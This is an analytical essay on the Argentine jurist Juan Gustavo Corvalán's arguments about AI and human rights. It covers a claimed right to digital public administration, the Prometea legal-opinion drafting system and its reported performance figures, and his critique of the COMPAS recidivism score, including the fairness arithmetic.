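# Juan Gustavo Corvalán on artificial intelligence and human rights

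## Human rights law and the right to deal with the state digitally

Juan Gustavo Corvalán is an Argentine administrative lawyer who writes about what human rights law requires of governments that use artificial intelligence. Since 2017 he has argued that a state must use AI where it widens people's access to their rights, and must not let AI decide about basic rights without giving reasons. He also co-created Prometea, an AI system that drafts legal opinions for a prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires.

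His article *Administración Pública digital e inteligente* (2017), on digital and intelligent public administration, lists his posts at the time. He taught administrative law at the University of Buenos Aires and was a judge for administrative and tax cases in the City of Buenos Aires. He was then serving as the city's deputy attorney general for administrative and tax matters before its highest court. By 2025 he was directing the AI laboratory of the university's law faculty, according to Cutral Co al Instante, a news outlet in his home town in Neuquén province.

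### The treaty behind the argument

The American Convention on Human Rights of 1969 is the main human rights treaty of the Americas. The two bodies that apply it form the core of the Inter-American human rights system of the Organization of American States (OAS). The Inter-American Commission in Washington receives complaints and publishes reports, some through special rapporteurs. The Inter-American Court in San José, Costa Rica, decides cases against states that have accepted its jurisdiction and issues advisory opinions on questions of interpretation.

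Article 75(22) of the Argentine Constitution, which dates from the 1994 reform, gives constitutional rank to the American Convention and a list of other human rights treaties, whereas in many countries treaties rank below the constitution. An Argentine lawyer can therefore challenge a statute or an official decision for breaching the Convention much as for breaching the Constitution itself.

Conventionality control is the duty of national authorities to check domestic law and acts against the Convention as the Inter-American Court interprets it. The Court established it in *Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* (2006), a case about an amnesty that had blocked the prosecution of a killing after the 1973 coup. The duty first applied to judges, but later judgments extended it to every public authority. This matters to administrative lawyers because a ministry that designs an online service has to consider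 the Convention before any judge does. Not everyone in the region accepts the whole doctrine. Schiavi (2026), in *Buena administración en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, reports that his fellow Uruguayan jurist Augusto Durán Martínez accepts "some aspects" of it.

### From free expression to a digital counter

Corvalán argues that people have a fundamental right to deal with the public administration digitally. He cites norm after norm, in well over a hundred footnotes, without setting out a chain of premises, so the reader has to work out the steps of the argument.

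Corvalán begins with the OAS Charter, which commits member states to promote science and technology for human development, democracy and social justice. These are worded as goals for governments, and it is hard to see how an individual could claim a right based on them.

Article 13 of the Convention gives individuals a claim to freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. Corvalán reads it together with Advisory Opinion OC-5/85 (1985), which Costa Rica requested about its law requiring journalists to join a professional association before they could practise. The Court called free expression a cornerstone of democratic society and reasoned that a badly informed society is not fully free. Corvalán concludes that the right belongs to society as well as to the speaker, and adds that "freedom of the press" must by common sense cover digital media as well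 as paper. There is little to dispute in this, but the Costa Rican law was an obstacle created by the state, and a duty to remove such obstacles does not by itself require the state to provide a website.

The Commission came closer to recognising a duty to provide something in its 2013 report on freedom of expression and the internet, which linked wider access to closing the digital divide. Corvalán uses a definition of the divide that separates people who use digital technology routinely from those who cannot get it, or who have it but do not know how to use it. Miranda Bonilla (2021), in *El derecho de acceso a internet en la jurisprudencia*, finds three kinds of measures in the Commission's report: steps to include people, infrastructure plans that move progressively towards universal access, and bans on blocking. "Progressively" is a term used for social rights, which a state must fulfil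 over time and within its means.

Corvalán discusses "digital dignity" alongside the digital divide and treats it as part of self-determination and of human dignity. Part of a person now exists as data, and respect for the person has to extend to that data. For digital identity he borrows three criteria from the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà: people can see where their data flow, the authority handles only the data it needs, and there are limits on linking databases. The third criterion is hard to reconcile with the single government portal he also wants, which spares people from handing in the same document twice because agencies link their records. He does not say where the limit on linking falls.

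National law offers firmer support. Argentina's Law 27.078 of December 2014, known as *Argentina Digital*, guarantees a "human right to communications and telecommunications". As Corvalán read it in 2017, it also made communications technology a universal service, which every inhabitant should be able to get at a fair price whatever their address, income or abilities. But the law entitles people to a connection, which helps them deal with the tax office only if the office offers services online.

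Corvalán also draws on administrative law. European texts recognise a right to good administration. Schiavi explains that in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights this includes a hearing before an adverse measure, access to one's own file, and a duty on the administration to give reasons. Corvalán sees good administration as a family of access rights, meaning rights that depend on reaching the state, such as petition, public services, information and access to justice. He complains that lawyers developed the idea with little thought for the internet and treated new technology as a new format for the old paperwork. He prefers to speak of "optimal" administration, governed by a principle of maximisation, and cites treaties that promise everyone the highest attainable standard of health and children survival and development to the maximum extent possible.

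This seems to support his conclusion better than free expression does. If the state owes people the most it can achieve, its duty grows as technology lets it achieve more. The weak point is that the treaties attach the maximum to particular rights, such as health, while Corvalán applies it to public administration in general. He also probably does not need the new label. In the Uruguayan doctrine that Schiavi follows, good administration already means pursuing public ends in the most suitable way available, not a midpoint between bad and optimal.

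### The Costa Rican rulings

Corvalán cites a foreign court that has explicitly recognised the right. In 2014 the Constitutional Chamber of Costa Rica's Supreme Court heard a complaint against the Road Safety Council, the agency that licenses drivers. The council had withdrawn an online service that let people book appointments and handle licence paperwork. In the passage Corvalán quotes, the chamber called this a regressive decision that harmed a fundamental right to deal electronically with public authorities. It noted that people now had markedly fewer ways to contact the administration, and it ordered the council to keep the online service.

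The reasoning depends on the word "regressive". A state that has extended a right may not simply withdraw the extension, and the chamber stressed that the council had already made the tool available to users. The ruling therefore protects an existing online service, but the quoted passage does not settle whether an agency that never had one must build it. The ruling also does not bind anyone in Argentina, because conventionality control brings the Inter-American Court's interpretations into national law, but not the judgments of a neighbouring country's constitutional court.

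The right had a basis in the chamber's earlier cases, which Miranda Bonilla traces. In 2010 a resident complained that the state provider had refused an internet connection, first because the home was in a marginal neighbourhood and then because the infrastructure was lacking. The chamber ordered the provider to connect the home, citing the American Convention among its grounds, and rejected distance and low profitability as excuses. In 2011 it went further, describing the digital divide as a breach of equality under both the Costa Rican constitution and article 24 of the Convention.

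In *El acceso a Internet como derecho fundamental*, Miranda Bonilla treats internet access as a social right that the state must satisfy with public services. The Costa Rican court derived a positive duty from article 13, though mostly for cables and connections. Costa Rica has since made the right explicit. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, records a 2023 amendment that writes access to telecommunications and information technology into the constitution.

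A second ruling from 2014, however, went against the same road safety agency. Costa Rican traffic law required motorists to register an email address so that the agency could notify them of fines and expired licences. The chamber struck down this requirement, as The Tico Times' *No more mandatory email registration for drivers, Constitutional Chamber rules* (2014) reported. The ombudsman's office had brought the case, according to Q Costa Rica's *Constitutional Court Decision Puts An End To The Traffic Cameras*. Under the requirement, drivers who gave no address could not later contest a fine by saying they had not been notified. Q Costa Rica's *Constitutional Court Strikes Down Email Requirement For Notification of Traffic Fines* reported that the chamber ruled as it did because not all drivers have email, and that only about 125,000 of an expected 500,000 drivers had registered.

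In one year, the chamber stopped the agency both from removing a digital channel and from forcing one on people. The two decisions are reasonably consistent if people have a right to choose how they deal with the state. They are hard to reconcile with the view that human rights law simply favours digital government over paper.

### From digital services to AI

Corvalán concedes that treaties do not identify access to communication services as a separate human right, but he argues that they deal with many aspects of communication, which a dynamic reading can connect. This argument supports a right to use digital media. But petition and equality seem to be better foundations than expression for a right to deal with the state digitally, because a person who cannot get an appointment has lost access to a service more than a chance to speak. Corvalán lists petition among the access rights and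 discusses equality in relation to vulnerable groups, but he could rely on both more.

The last third of the article turns to AI, which Corvalán describes as software that processes information to solve problems or make decisions that once only human brains could handle. He adds that it need not imitate the brain to do so, just as aircraft engineers did not have to copy birds. In his examples, a public administration could offer its procedures through a voice assistant like Apple's Siri, take complaints by chat so that people don't have to search through web pages, or let patients ask for their own health records. From these examples he predicts that access to AI will be among the most important rights of the coming years.

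His main argument for this is that the state spends far more on buildings, service desks, cleaning and paper than some AI systems would cost. He gives no figures. Even if he did, the argument would support a policy, but it would not show that a government breaches a person's rights under the Convention by not offering a chatbot.

His example of people with impaired sight is much better. They could use voice assistants to complete procedures that are otherwise difficult for them. This example has a legal basis, since the UN disability convention obliges states to take measures so that people with disabilities can seek and receive information on equal terms. But the right is then to the procedure, and AI is one means of delivering it. If a well-made form or a clerk on the telephone served the person equally well, human rights law would give no reason to prefer AI.

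More recent writing on the Inter-American framework mostly supports the cautious half of his position. In *Tecnologías emergentes y derechos humanos bajo la perspectiva del marco jurídico interamericano*, Del Campo (2025) applies the Convention to AI and other new technologies, focusing on privacy, freedom of expression, equality and due process. The Inter-American Institute of Human Rights first published the paper, but it is a scholar's reading and does not have the authority of the Court or the Commission. She agrees with Corvalán that existing treaties can govern new technology if lawyers interpret them in an evolving way. But all four rights concern how states and companies may use AI, and none entitles people to have it.

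Del Campo also warns that rules written for a whole technology tend to be vague and can give the impression of a legal vacuum, which invites claims for new rights. She considers rules for specific uses more precise and sees them as a complement to the general ones. On that view, the Costa Rican chamber was right to ask what happened to drivers when one booking page disappeared, and claims to a general right of access to AI call for caution. In 2026, Schiavi likewise presents dignity, equality and good administration as conditions on the state's use of AI.

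### People offline and "inclusive innovation"

Corvalán recognizes that a right to digital government could easily make life worse for people who have no use for it. He writes that the state cannot treat connected and unconnected citizens alike, and that technology has to adapt to social settings because communities adopt it for different reasons. Under the remedy he calls inclusive innovation, the administration should introduce new technology from the standpoint of people and their rights, and teach digital skills as it does so. He wants several channels to operate side by side and says explicitly that he does not mean to abolish face-to-face contact.

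He also argues that the gains reach people who never go online. When an office stops moving paper files, a citizen in Neuquén, in the south, is saved as many days as one in Salta, in the north. This is plausible, since electronic files can speed up requests made at a counter, but they do not help people whose local counter has closed.

Miranda Bonilla derives a stricter rule than Corvalán's from the Costa Rican case law. He writes that authorities must let people access public services by traditional, physical means as well as electronic ones, to avoid deepening the digital divide. Corvalán relies on design and a gradual transition, and he does not say what an official should do when the budget can cover a service counter or an app but not both.

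That choice involves a trade-off because Corvalán's case for AI rests so heavily on savings, and closing buildings and service desks saves money. A 2017 decree set up Argentina's national digital platform, which kept in-person offices and also included telephone lines, text messages, a portal and mobile apps. An administration that runs all of these pays for both the old and the new channels, at least until enough people have switched that it can reduce in-person service without excluding anyone.

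## Prometea: using AI to widen access to justice

Corvalán put his case for AI in government into practice with Prometea, which drafts legal opinions (*dictámenes*). These are the written advice a prosecutor's office gives a court on how to decide a case. The court writes its own judgment and can depart from the advice. Corvalán's team began using Prometea in 2017 in his office, which advises the highest court of the City of Buenos Aires.

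### The case for using AI

To exercise many rights, people must first apply to a government office. Those who give up after repeated paperwork and waiting lose the right in practice. Corvalán (2018), in *Inteligencia artificial*, argues that citizens lose out when the state is slow to adopt new technology. He expects AI to help vulnerable people and people with disabilities most, who presumably find each extra step hardest.

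The tool Corvalán has in mind follows an idea that the computer scientist Tom Gruber presented in 2008 as "intelligence at the interface". Users choose a path through links on a web page, a channel on a portal, and search terms in a search engine. With intelligence at the interface, they only state a need, by voice or chat, and the software connects to other systems and carries out the steps. Corvalán puts both Siri and Prometea in this group. Such an interface needs a lot of information about its user, which is awkward because he also wants authorities to handle only the data they need. In a footnote about health records, he adds that strong data protection has to come first.

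He then makes the bolder claim that technology which serves rights in this way becomes a right itself. His legal support is the *Argentina Digital* law, which seems a weak basis for a right to AI. Prometea is also an odd example, because employees of the prosecutor's office use it, and the person whose housing is at stake never does. That person does have a right to a hearing within a reasonable time, under article 8 of the American Convention. If an office could meet that standard only with software, the state would arguably have to use it, which comes close to what Corvalán wants without requiring a new right.

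Corvalán argues that even poorer states have to work on basic needs and new problems together, because otherwise the range of rights violations grows. Prosecutors still have to deal with drug trafficking and armed robbery, but they cannot put off online harassment, grooming and fraud until they have finished. He acknowledges that development is uneven, noting that 1.3 billion people had no electricity when he wrote, and that some Argentine provinces had not begun to digitise their administration while the capital had already passed more than 58 rules on the subject.

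The comparison works for new harms, since people in every province already suffer them, but it works less well for new tools, because a province that spends money on software has less to spend on water. Corvalán gives no rule for making that choice. He could have answered more directly that delay in court is itself a basic problem, at least for a family suing for somewhere to live.

### Drafting by rules

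The first version of Prometea was a voice and chat assistant. Corvalán (2017), in *La primera inteligencia artificial predictiva al servicio de la Justicia*, describes a pilot that had run for several months on paper files. A staff member opened the file and worked out what kind of opinion it needed. They then greeted Prometea aloud on a phone, or typed to it as they would on WhatsApp, and gave the file number when prompted.

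Prometea fetched the case heading from the court's website and put it into one of the office's model opinions, chosen to match the subject the user named, such as housing. It displayed a warning if the model opinion did not apply because a deadline had passed or a formal requirement was missing. The user then went through a series of questions and answers while Prometea inserted the relevant laws and decrees. At the end, the user could print or download the draft, or email it to a colleague for correction. Staff checked every draft before it went for signature.

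The drafting part is an expert system, meaning software that applies rules people wrote in advance, and it involves no prediction. *Artificial Intelligence and Work* (Cevasco, Corvalán and Le Fevre Cervini, 2019) includes a decision tree, a branching series of questions, for one of the formal checks the office makes. The same answers always lead to the same end of the tree, so a lawyer can trace a paragraph in the draft to an answer somebody gave.

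### Drafting by prediction

By late September 2017 the team had added a predictive part, which Corvalán then described as only days old. A member of staff enters the file's number before anyone has read the file. Prometea then finds the heading, links it to the number of the original lawsuit and retrieves the rulings of the two lower courts from the city judiciary's website. It compares these rulings with earlier cases, including more than 1,400 opinions that the office issued in 2016 and 2017, and proposes a model opinion.

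Corvalán (2020) explains in *PROMETEA* that the team began by grouping those 1,400 opinions and more than 2,400 judgments by topic and subtopic. They then trained the software to recognise patterns in each group, mostly keywords. The software suggested keywords, and lawyers accepted, improved or discarded them. When a new case matches an old group, Prometea looks up how the office or court dealt with the old cases and proposes the same answer.

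The rule-based part produces a text from a person's answers, and the predictive part finds the past cases that a new one most resembles. "Prediction" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the result in the 2017 version is the model opinion that the office would probably have chosen, not a forecast of how the judges will rule.

A housing case shows the difference. Suppose a mother has sued the city for a housing subsidy and won in both lower courts, and the city has appealed to the highest court. With the rule-based assistant, an employee reads the file, then enters the case number and the subject, housing. If the city appealed too late, Prometea displays a warning that the standard housing model does not apply. If the appeal was on time, the employee answers Prometea's questions and gets a draft.

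With the predictive part, the employee enters only the number. The software finds that the two rulings share key terms with a group of earlier housing cases in which the office had, say, advised the court to reject the city's appeal, and proposes that model again. This saves the first reading of the file, but a lawyer might notice something unusual during that reading. Perhaps one of the children has a disability, and the lower courts described it in words not used in the earlier rulings. The software could still match the case to the ordinary housing group, and the mistake would stand unless the person checking the draft went back to the file.

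Corvalán reports that when a colleague sorted a file under the wrong subject, Prometea suggested the right one. Best Practice AI describes a demonstration in which Ignacio Raffa spoke the file number 15099 into his phone and seconds later had a draft on a public housing case, with the office's letterhead and the usual legal jargon.

### What the figures measure

Almost all the figures on Prometea come from the people who built or used it. Later publications repeat them, often without giving the sample. *Inteligencia artificial en el sistema judicial argentino* (Böhmer, Guillen and Zamarreño, 2026), a paper for the Argentine think tank CIPPEC, takes some of its figures from a 2022 report by the OECD and the development bank CAF. The Inter-American Development Bank published a longer study in 2020, and the UNESCO Chair's *PROMETEA* summarises that study's main results.

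| Figure | Reported by | Sample and baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 912 non-criminal opinions in 2016 | Corvalán | The office's own count for the year before Prometea |
| 200% to 288% more efficient | Corvalán | His team's test on more than 40 files, apparently against manual drafting |
| 1,000 housing opinions in 45 days, down from 174 | Corvalán | Traditional drafting as the baseline; no sample |
| 490 cases a month, up from about 130 | Böhmer and colleagues | Secondhand; 658 cases in total from 2017 to 2020 |
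| 42 days for one type of housing case, down from 190 | UNESCO Chair | Results of the development bank's study; no sample in the summary |
| 96% success in prediction | Corvalán | No sample and no definition of success |
| 90% precision | Böhmer and colleagues | Secondhand, for use from 2017 to 2020 |

Several of these figures are probably the same result in different forms. Going from 174 days to 45 means producing about 287% more in the same time, almost exactly the top of the range from the 40-file test. With 22 working days in a month, the same two speeds come to about 126 and 489 opinions a month, very close to the 130 and 490 in the CIPPEC paper. Somebody seems to have timed a small number of drafts and scaled up. The office could hardly have finished 490 such opinions a month in practice, since it needed to write only 76 a month in 2016.

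The day counts are easy to misread for the same reason. Corvalán's 45 days is the time needed to write 1,000 opinions. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Argentina*, an entry in an Oxford atlas of AI in justice systems, reports that Prometea cut the time to resolve cases requiring trial from 167 days to 38. That figure probably comes from the development bank's study, whose housing figures are so close to Corvalán's that they may also describe batches of documents. If so, nobody has shown that any family got its answer months earlier. A faster opinion shortens one stage of a case, and the case may still have to wait in court.

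The gain in drafting time still seems real. If one person works eight-hour days, 1,000 opinions take about 84 minutes each at the manual rate of 174 days, and about 22 minutes each at the Prometea rate of 45 days. The software makes its prediction in under 20 seconds, so most of the 22 minutes would be human work, which leaves some time for a proper check. The manual time is less certain than it looks, since sources differ on another task the team automated. Corvalán says a set of tender documents took two hours to prepare by hand, while the figure in the development bank's study is 90 minutes.

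In 2017 Corvalán hoped that Prometea would draft more than half of his office's opinions by the end of the year. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that Prometea automates around 50% of the ordinary workload, but gives no count. The 658 cases suggest a smaller share. Half of the 2016 caseload would be 456 opinions a year, and at that rate Prometea would have passed 658 in about a year and a half.

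Accuracy is harder to judge, because Corvalán does not explain what counts as a success in the 96%. He is much more open about a later test on traffic accident lawsuits, where the claim fails if something, such as the victim's own fault, breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the damage. His team used 400 first-instance rulings to teach Prometea to detect such a break. It was right in 81.4% of cases at first, and in 83 of 86 after the team refined the keywords. In a trial on 18 randomly chosen rulings from Buenos Aires Province, it got 17 right in four minutes. It had set aside two of those 17 for human review because they had nothing to do with traffic, and in all of the other 15 it answered that the link was unbroken.

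The team then tried Prometea on 258 rulings from the City of Buenos Aires, a separate jurisdiction, and it was right in 73.3% of them. Corvalán calls this very positive because Prometea had not trained on the city's rulings, although he also names the city as a main source of the 400 training rulings. He expects more than 90% after proper training. But by his own figures, the causal link held in 90.7% of the city's traffic cases, so a program that always answered "unbroken" would have been right about nine times in ten. The result in the province is better. Prometea was right in 83 out of 86 rulings there, well above what a constant answer would achieve, since the link broke in 29.1% of cases. But he does not say whether the team had kept those 86 rulings separate from the ones it used to refine the keywords.

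An outside evaluation would settle much of this. Corvalán himself holds that the designers of a system that affects fundamental rights should not take part in validating it, and the published tests of Prometea's accuracy do not meet that standard.

### Colombia, Paraguay and the Inter-American Court

Prometea spread quickly, at least as a pilot. Corvalán presented it to the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States. fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's initiative on responsible AI, lists several Argentine jurisdictions that used it. According to Corvalán, the city's civil registry used Prometea to process a year's 6,000 record corrections in two months instead of eight.

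The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose interpretations matter greatly to Corvalán's legal argument, has used Prometea for clerical work. The system produces more than 100 notices to states in under two minutes, in the Court's four official languages, and searches the Court's earlier judgments. This is probably the safest of its uses, because a clerk can catch a mistake in a notice fairly easily.

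Colombia's Constitutional Court and the Universidad del Rosario piloted Prometea on a more delicate task, searching the texts of *tutela* rulings for urgent health cases. A *tutela* is a quick action to protect a fundamental right, which Colombians can bring before almost any judge. The rulings then go to the Constitutional Court, which selects a few for review. Corvalán says the court receives 2,700 a day. He reports that selection took two minutes with Prometea instead of 96 days, but doesn't say how many rulings that covered.

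Human staff supervised the pilot, but supervision is harder here than in Buenos Aires. A prosecutor who gets a bad draft at least sees it, but if the software fails to flag an urgent *tutela* among thousands, quite possibly nobody at the court will ever read it. The court later adopted a successor called PretorIA, which helps staff search and sort the rulings.

In 2019, Paraguay's judiciary began negotiating for Prometea, which it wanted to use in the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court. The Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC objects to the plan. TEDIC's *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, written after a hearing on the subject at the Inter-American Commission's 192nd session, reports no progress towards putting the tool into use. The group wants an impact assessment first to find out whether Prometea would reduce delays. It also argues that software made for structured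 administrative procedures may not suit a constitutional court, where cases follow different rules.

Corvalán generally holds that Prometea adapts well because a team can train it on the patterns of each new setting. The traffic test partly supports both sides. Performance fell sharply when the software moved from the province to the city, even though the country and type of lawsuit stayed the same, and local training might have fixed that. But such training takes work, and Böhmer and colleagues report that each new category of case needed so much retraining and adjustment that people began to question whether Prometea could scale.

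### Critics and his replies

Corvalán has answered questions about transparency most fully. He writes that every algorithm in Prometea is traceable, meaning that its steps can be reconstructed. The traffic version shows the patterns behind its answer, such as the victim's fault. His claim of traceability is believable for keywords and decision trees, but he also mentions a statistical method for finding themes in documents, which is harder to explain to a layperson. Traceability also mainly helps people who have access to the system. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, prosecutors have to review Prometea's output but do not have to disclose that they used it. Litigants may therefore not know that software wrote the first draft, which leaves them little reason to ask how it worked.

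Lucía Camacho of the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, writing about courts in Latin America generally and not Prometea in particular, criticises the lack of rules on dependence on proprietary technology and the absence of litigants and civil society from decisions about these systems. The criticism about proprietary technology seems to apply to Prometea. Corvalán presents it as the work of the prosecutor's office and the university laboratory, whereas the Blavatnik School names a private company, ZTZ Tech Group, as its creator. Corvalán also states that the software and the data sit on one server outside the organisation that uses them. He stresses that specialists design each version with that organisation's technical team. This gives the organisation a say in the design, but that does not settle what happens to the data or the service if the relationship ends.

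Lawyers may also come to rely on the drafts. Best Practice AI and the Blavatnik School both repeat an early count in which the office approved all 33 of Prometea's drafts. Perhaps the drafts were good, since the cases were simple and repetitive, but the office would also have approved them all if reviewers had stopped looking closely. Recording how often and how much reviewers changed the drafts would help to distinguish these explanations. Corvalán replies that AI cannot take over institutions' authority to decide, and that people and software work side by side. As routine work shrinks, he argues, staff have more time for difficult cases. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on managers giving staff that time rather than more files.

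Most of the published results concern speed. Böhmer and colleagues cite the OECD's view that evidence on AI in courts is still too fragmentary and too reliant on pilots to support a general conclusion about the quality of justice. Corvalán's one argument about quality is that, in the traffic project, an appeal judge could check within seconds whether a ruling fits other judges' decisions in similar cases, which should help courts treat like cases alike. This would help less where the earlier decisions were wrong, because the software would quickly propose the same mistake again.

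### Whether Prometea is still in use

Corvalán's office has started to replace Prometea. Böhmer and colleagues reported in April 2026 that its developers began in 2024 to use generative AI, including ChatGPT, in its place for certain legal tasks. Since May 2024, the office has used ChatGPT in some wage claims by public employees. According to the Living Library, quoting the news site Rest of World, staff upload the case documents, and ChatGPT suggests a classification from a catalogue of templates and drafts a decision. Prometea did much the same job. The office's own studies found that drafting took about ten minutes instead of an hour, and by late 2024 it had used ChatGPT for 20 decisions.

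"We have become editors," Corvalán told Rest of World, which also reported concern among judges and independent legal experts. Using ChatGPT weakens his answer on transparency, because staff can trace a keyword or a branch of a decision tree but not how ChatGPT arrives at a sentence.

The Blavatnik School of Government's entry, which describes the situation in August 2025, still presents Prometea as a working tool. It quotes the Argentine lawyer Agustín Mogni as saying that prosecutors use the tool mainly for traffic violations and basic legal opinions. But the entry also repeats the early count of 33 drafts as if it were current, so it is weak evidence of how much prosecutors use Prometea now. Neither source gives a date when the office stopped using it or plans to stop. Most likely Prometea still handles some routine documents in 2026, while generative AI takes over a growing share of the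 drafting.

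## COMPAS: why he rejects unexplained risk scores

Corvalán's main example of harmful AI is COMPAS, a program that American courts and prison services use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. In August 2017 he published a news column warning against AI as an "oracle" of the criminal justice system. He then made the case against COMPAS, in almost the same words, in his 2017 and 2018 articles on Prometea. A judge who receives a COMPAS score isn't given the reasoning behind it, whereas a prosecutor can read Prometea's draft and correct it.

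### What the score means

The company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed COMPAS. Its questionnaire has 137 items, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The items cover, for example, whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of these items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

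The COMPAS score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It ranks a person against a comparison population, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Corvalán explains that if someone scores 4, about 60% of that population looks riskier. In his example, a 25-year-old who first offended at 16 would score 8 or more, while an older person could score low even after a serious crime.

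His evidence comes from *Machine Bias*, an investigation that the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica published in May 2016. The reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Only 20% of those predicted to commit violent crimes did so. For offences of all kinds, including misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence, 61% of those predicted to reoffend did so.

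Corvalán calls the violence score notably unreliable, but the 20% figure is low partly because violent reoffending is uncommon. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* also tested how often COMPAS ranks two defendants correctly by risk. It did so about 64% of the time for all crimes and 65% for violent ones. Guessing would give 50%, and Northpointe's own rule of thumb for satisfactory accuracy is 70%. So COMPAS has some predictive value, though not much for a tool that can affect a person's liberty.

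The errors also differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants low risk, against 28% of black defendants.

Corvalán describes this gap without giving the percentages. He quotes two other figures, from a statistical model that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score for general reoffending, and 77% more likely for violent reoffending. These are relative increases. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, a serious charge and no later reoffending, ProPublica's coefficients imply that the chance of a medium or high score for general reoffending is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. For violent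 reoffending, the chances are about 10% and 17%.

The model is open to challenge because it sorts age into only three bands. If COMPAS uses exact age, and black defendants tend to be younger within each band, some of the effect the model attributes to race is due to age. Outsiders cannot check this against the formula because Northpointe keeps it secret.

### Race, gender and measures of fairness

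Corvalán writes that some American prediction tools use source code that takes race and gender into account, and calls this "structural algorithmic discrimination". For COMPAS, this is wrong about race, since ProPublica reports that race is not one of the tool's questions. He could have made a better argument from the same article. In it, Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan says that it is difficult to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that accuracy falls without them. A lawyer who makes this argument has to prove discrimination from the results, because the list of inputs would not reveal it.

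COMPAS uses gender. Corvalán cites the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man who argued on appeal that this was improper, but does not mention that Loomis lost. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignores gender will misclassify both. The Florida data support this. Northpointe has a version for women, but Broward County did not use it, and 47.5% of women rated high risk there reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Ignoring gender made these women look more dangerous than they were, which is a problem for Corvalán's demand that such systems make no distinctions of gender.

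Corvalán mentions only in a footnote that Northpointe accused ProPublica of technical errors. The company (now equivant) went further in its *Response to ProPublica*, which "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias and defends COMPAS by its "predictive parity", meaning that a high-risk flag is right about equally often for each group. In Broward County, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. ProPublica instead measured what share of the people who did *not* reoffend had been flagged. Both can be correct about the same data, as an invented example shows.

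| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffenders flagged (60% in both) | 300 | 120 |
| All flags (60% right in both) | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 10% |

The tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable, yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a false alarm in group A. The general relation is

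false-alarm rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p),

where *s* is the share of reoffenders flagged, *v* the share of flags that are right, and *p* the group's reoffending rate. If *s* and *v* are equal across groups and *p* is not, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false alarms at all.

Equalizing the false alarm rates would make the tool find a much smaller share of reoffenders in group A than in group B. To lower group A's false alarm rate to 10% while keeping 60% of its flags correct, the tool could make only 50 false alarms and 75 correct flags in that group. It would then find 15% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of group B's.

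In the ProPublica data, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the same arithmetic applies, with a smaller difference. But "reoffended" means a new arrest. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% is too high and some of the flags counted as correct should not be, which neither measure of fairness would detect.

A rule against discrimination therefore has to specify what must be equal. For parole, false alarms seem to matter most, because each one can keep someone in prison who would not have reoffended. However, the obvious way to equalise false alarm rates is to set a different cut-off score for each race. Corvalán wants to forbid that kind of distinction, and he does not address the conflict.

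### The duty to give reasons

His second objection would hold even if COMPAS treated every group alike. Corvalán asks the reader to imagine a lawsuit over a debt of 20,000 pesos. The judge analyses various factors and rules that nothing is owed, but does not explain how the factors were weighed. In Argentine law this is an "arbitrary judgment", which the Supreme Court can set aside. He argues that a COMPAS score is arbitrary in the same way, because nobody explains to the defendant how the software weighs the factors behind it. He concludes that Argentina's constitution and the American Convention, which has constitutional rank there, bar judges from using such a system to help decide on parole. In a footnote he accepts that legal systems differ on this, since juries in common-law countries give no reasons for their verdicts.

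The comparison is good, but it works only when the score changes the judge's decision. In the debt case, the judge's own reasoning is missing, while a COMPAS score is one piece of evidence for a judge who still has to write a decision. If the judge refuses parole because the prisoner attacked a guard, and adds that the score also supports refusal, the prisoner knows the reason and can contest it.

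ProPublica describes such a case, which Corvalán does not use. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. Nobody had explained to Zilly how his COMPAS scores were calculated, but the judge called them "about as bad as it could be" and imposed two years in state prison. After Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, the judge cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

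Argentina's Penal Code requires an individualised expert forecast before a judge grants parole. Northpointe's user guide, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin quotes, describes risk assessment as "predicting group behavior", so COMPAS alone would probably not meet that requirement even if Northpointe published every detail of the tool.

Corvalán goes further and writes that AI cannot be applied in these fields "today". This does not follow from his argument, which excludes only scores that nobody can explain. His argument would allow a published table that gives points for age and earlier arrests. Such a table might also predict as well as COMPAS. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the Wisconsin judges, cites a study of parole risk in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS.

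COMPAS also does not quite fit his description of a black box, a program that "evolves" until humans cannot follow it. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but withheld the exact calculations as proprietary. The company could therefore disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors. A court order to do so could solve much of the problem, although an order to publish the code of a large neural network would achieve far less.

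### What the Wisconsin court decided

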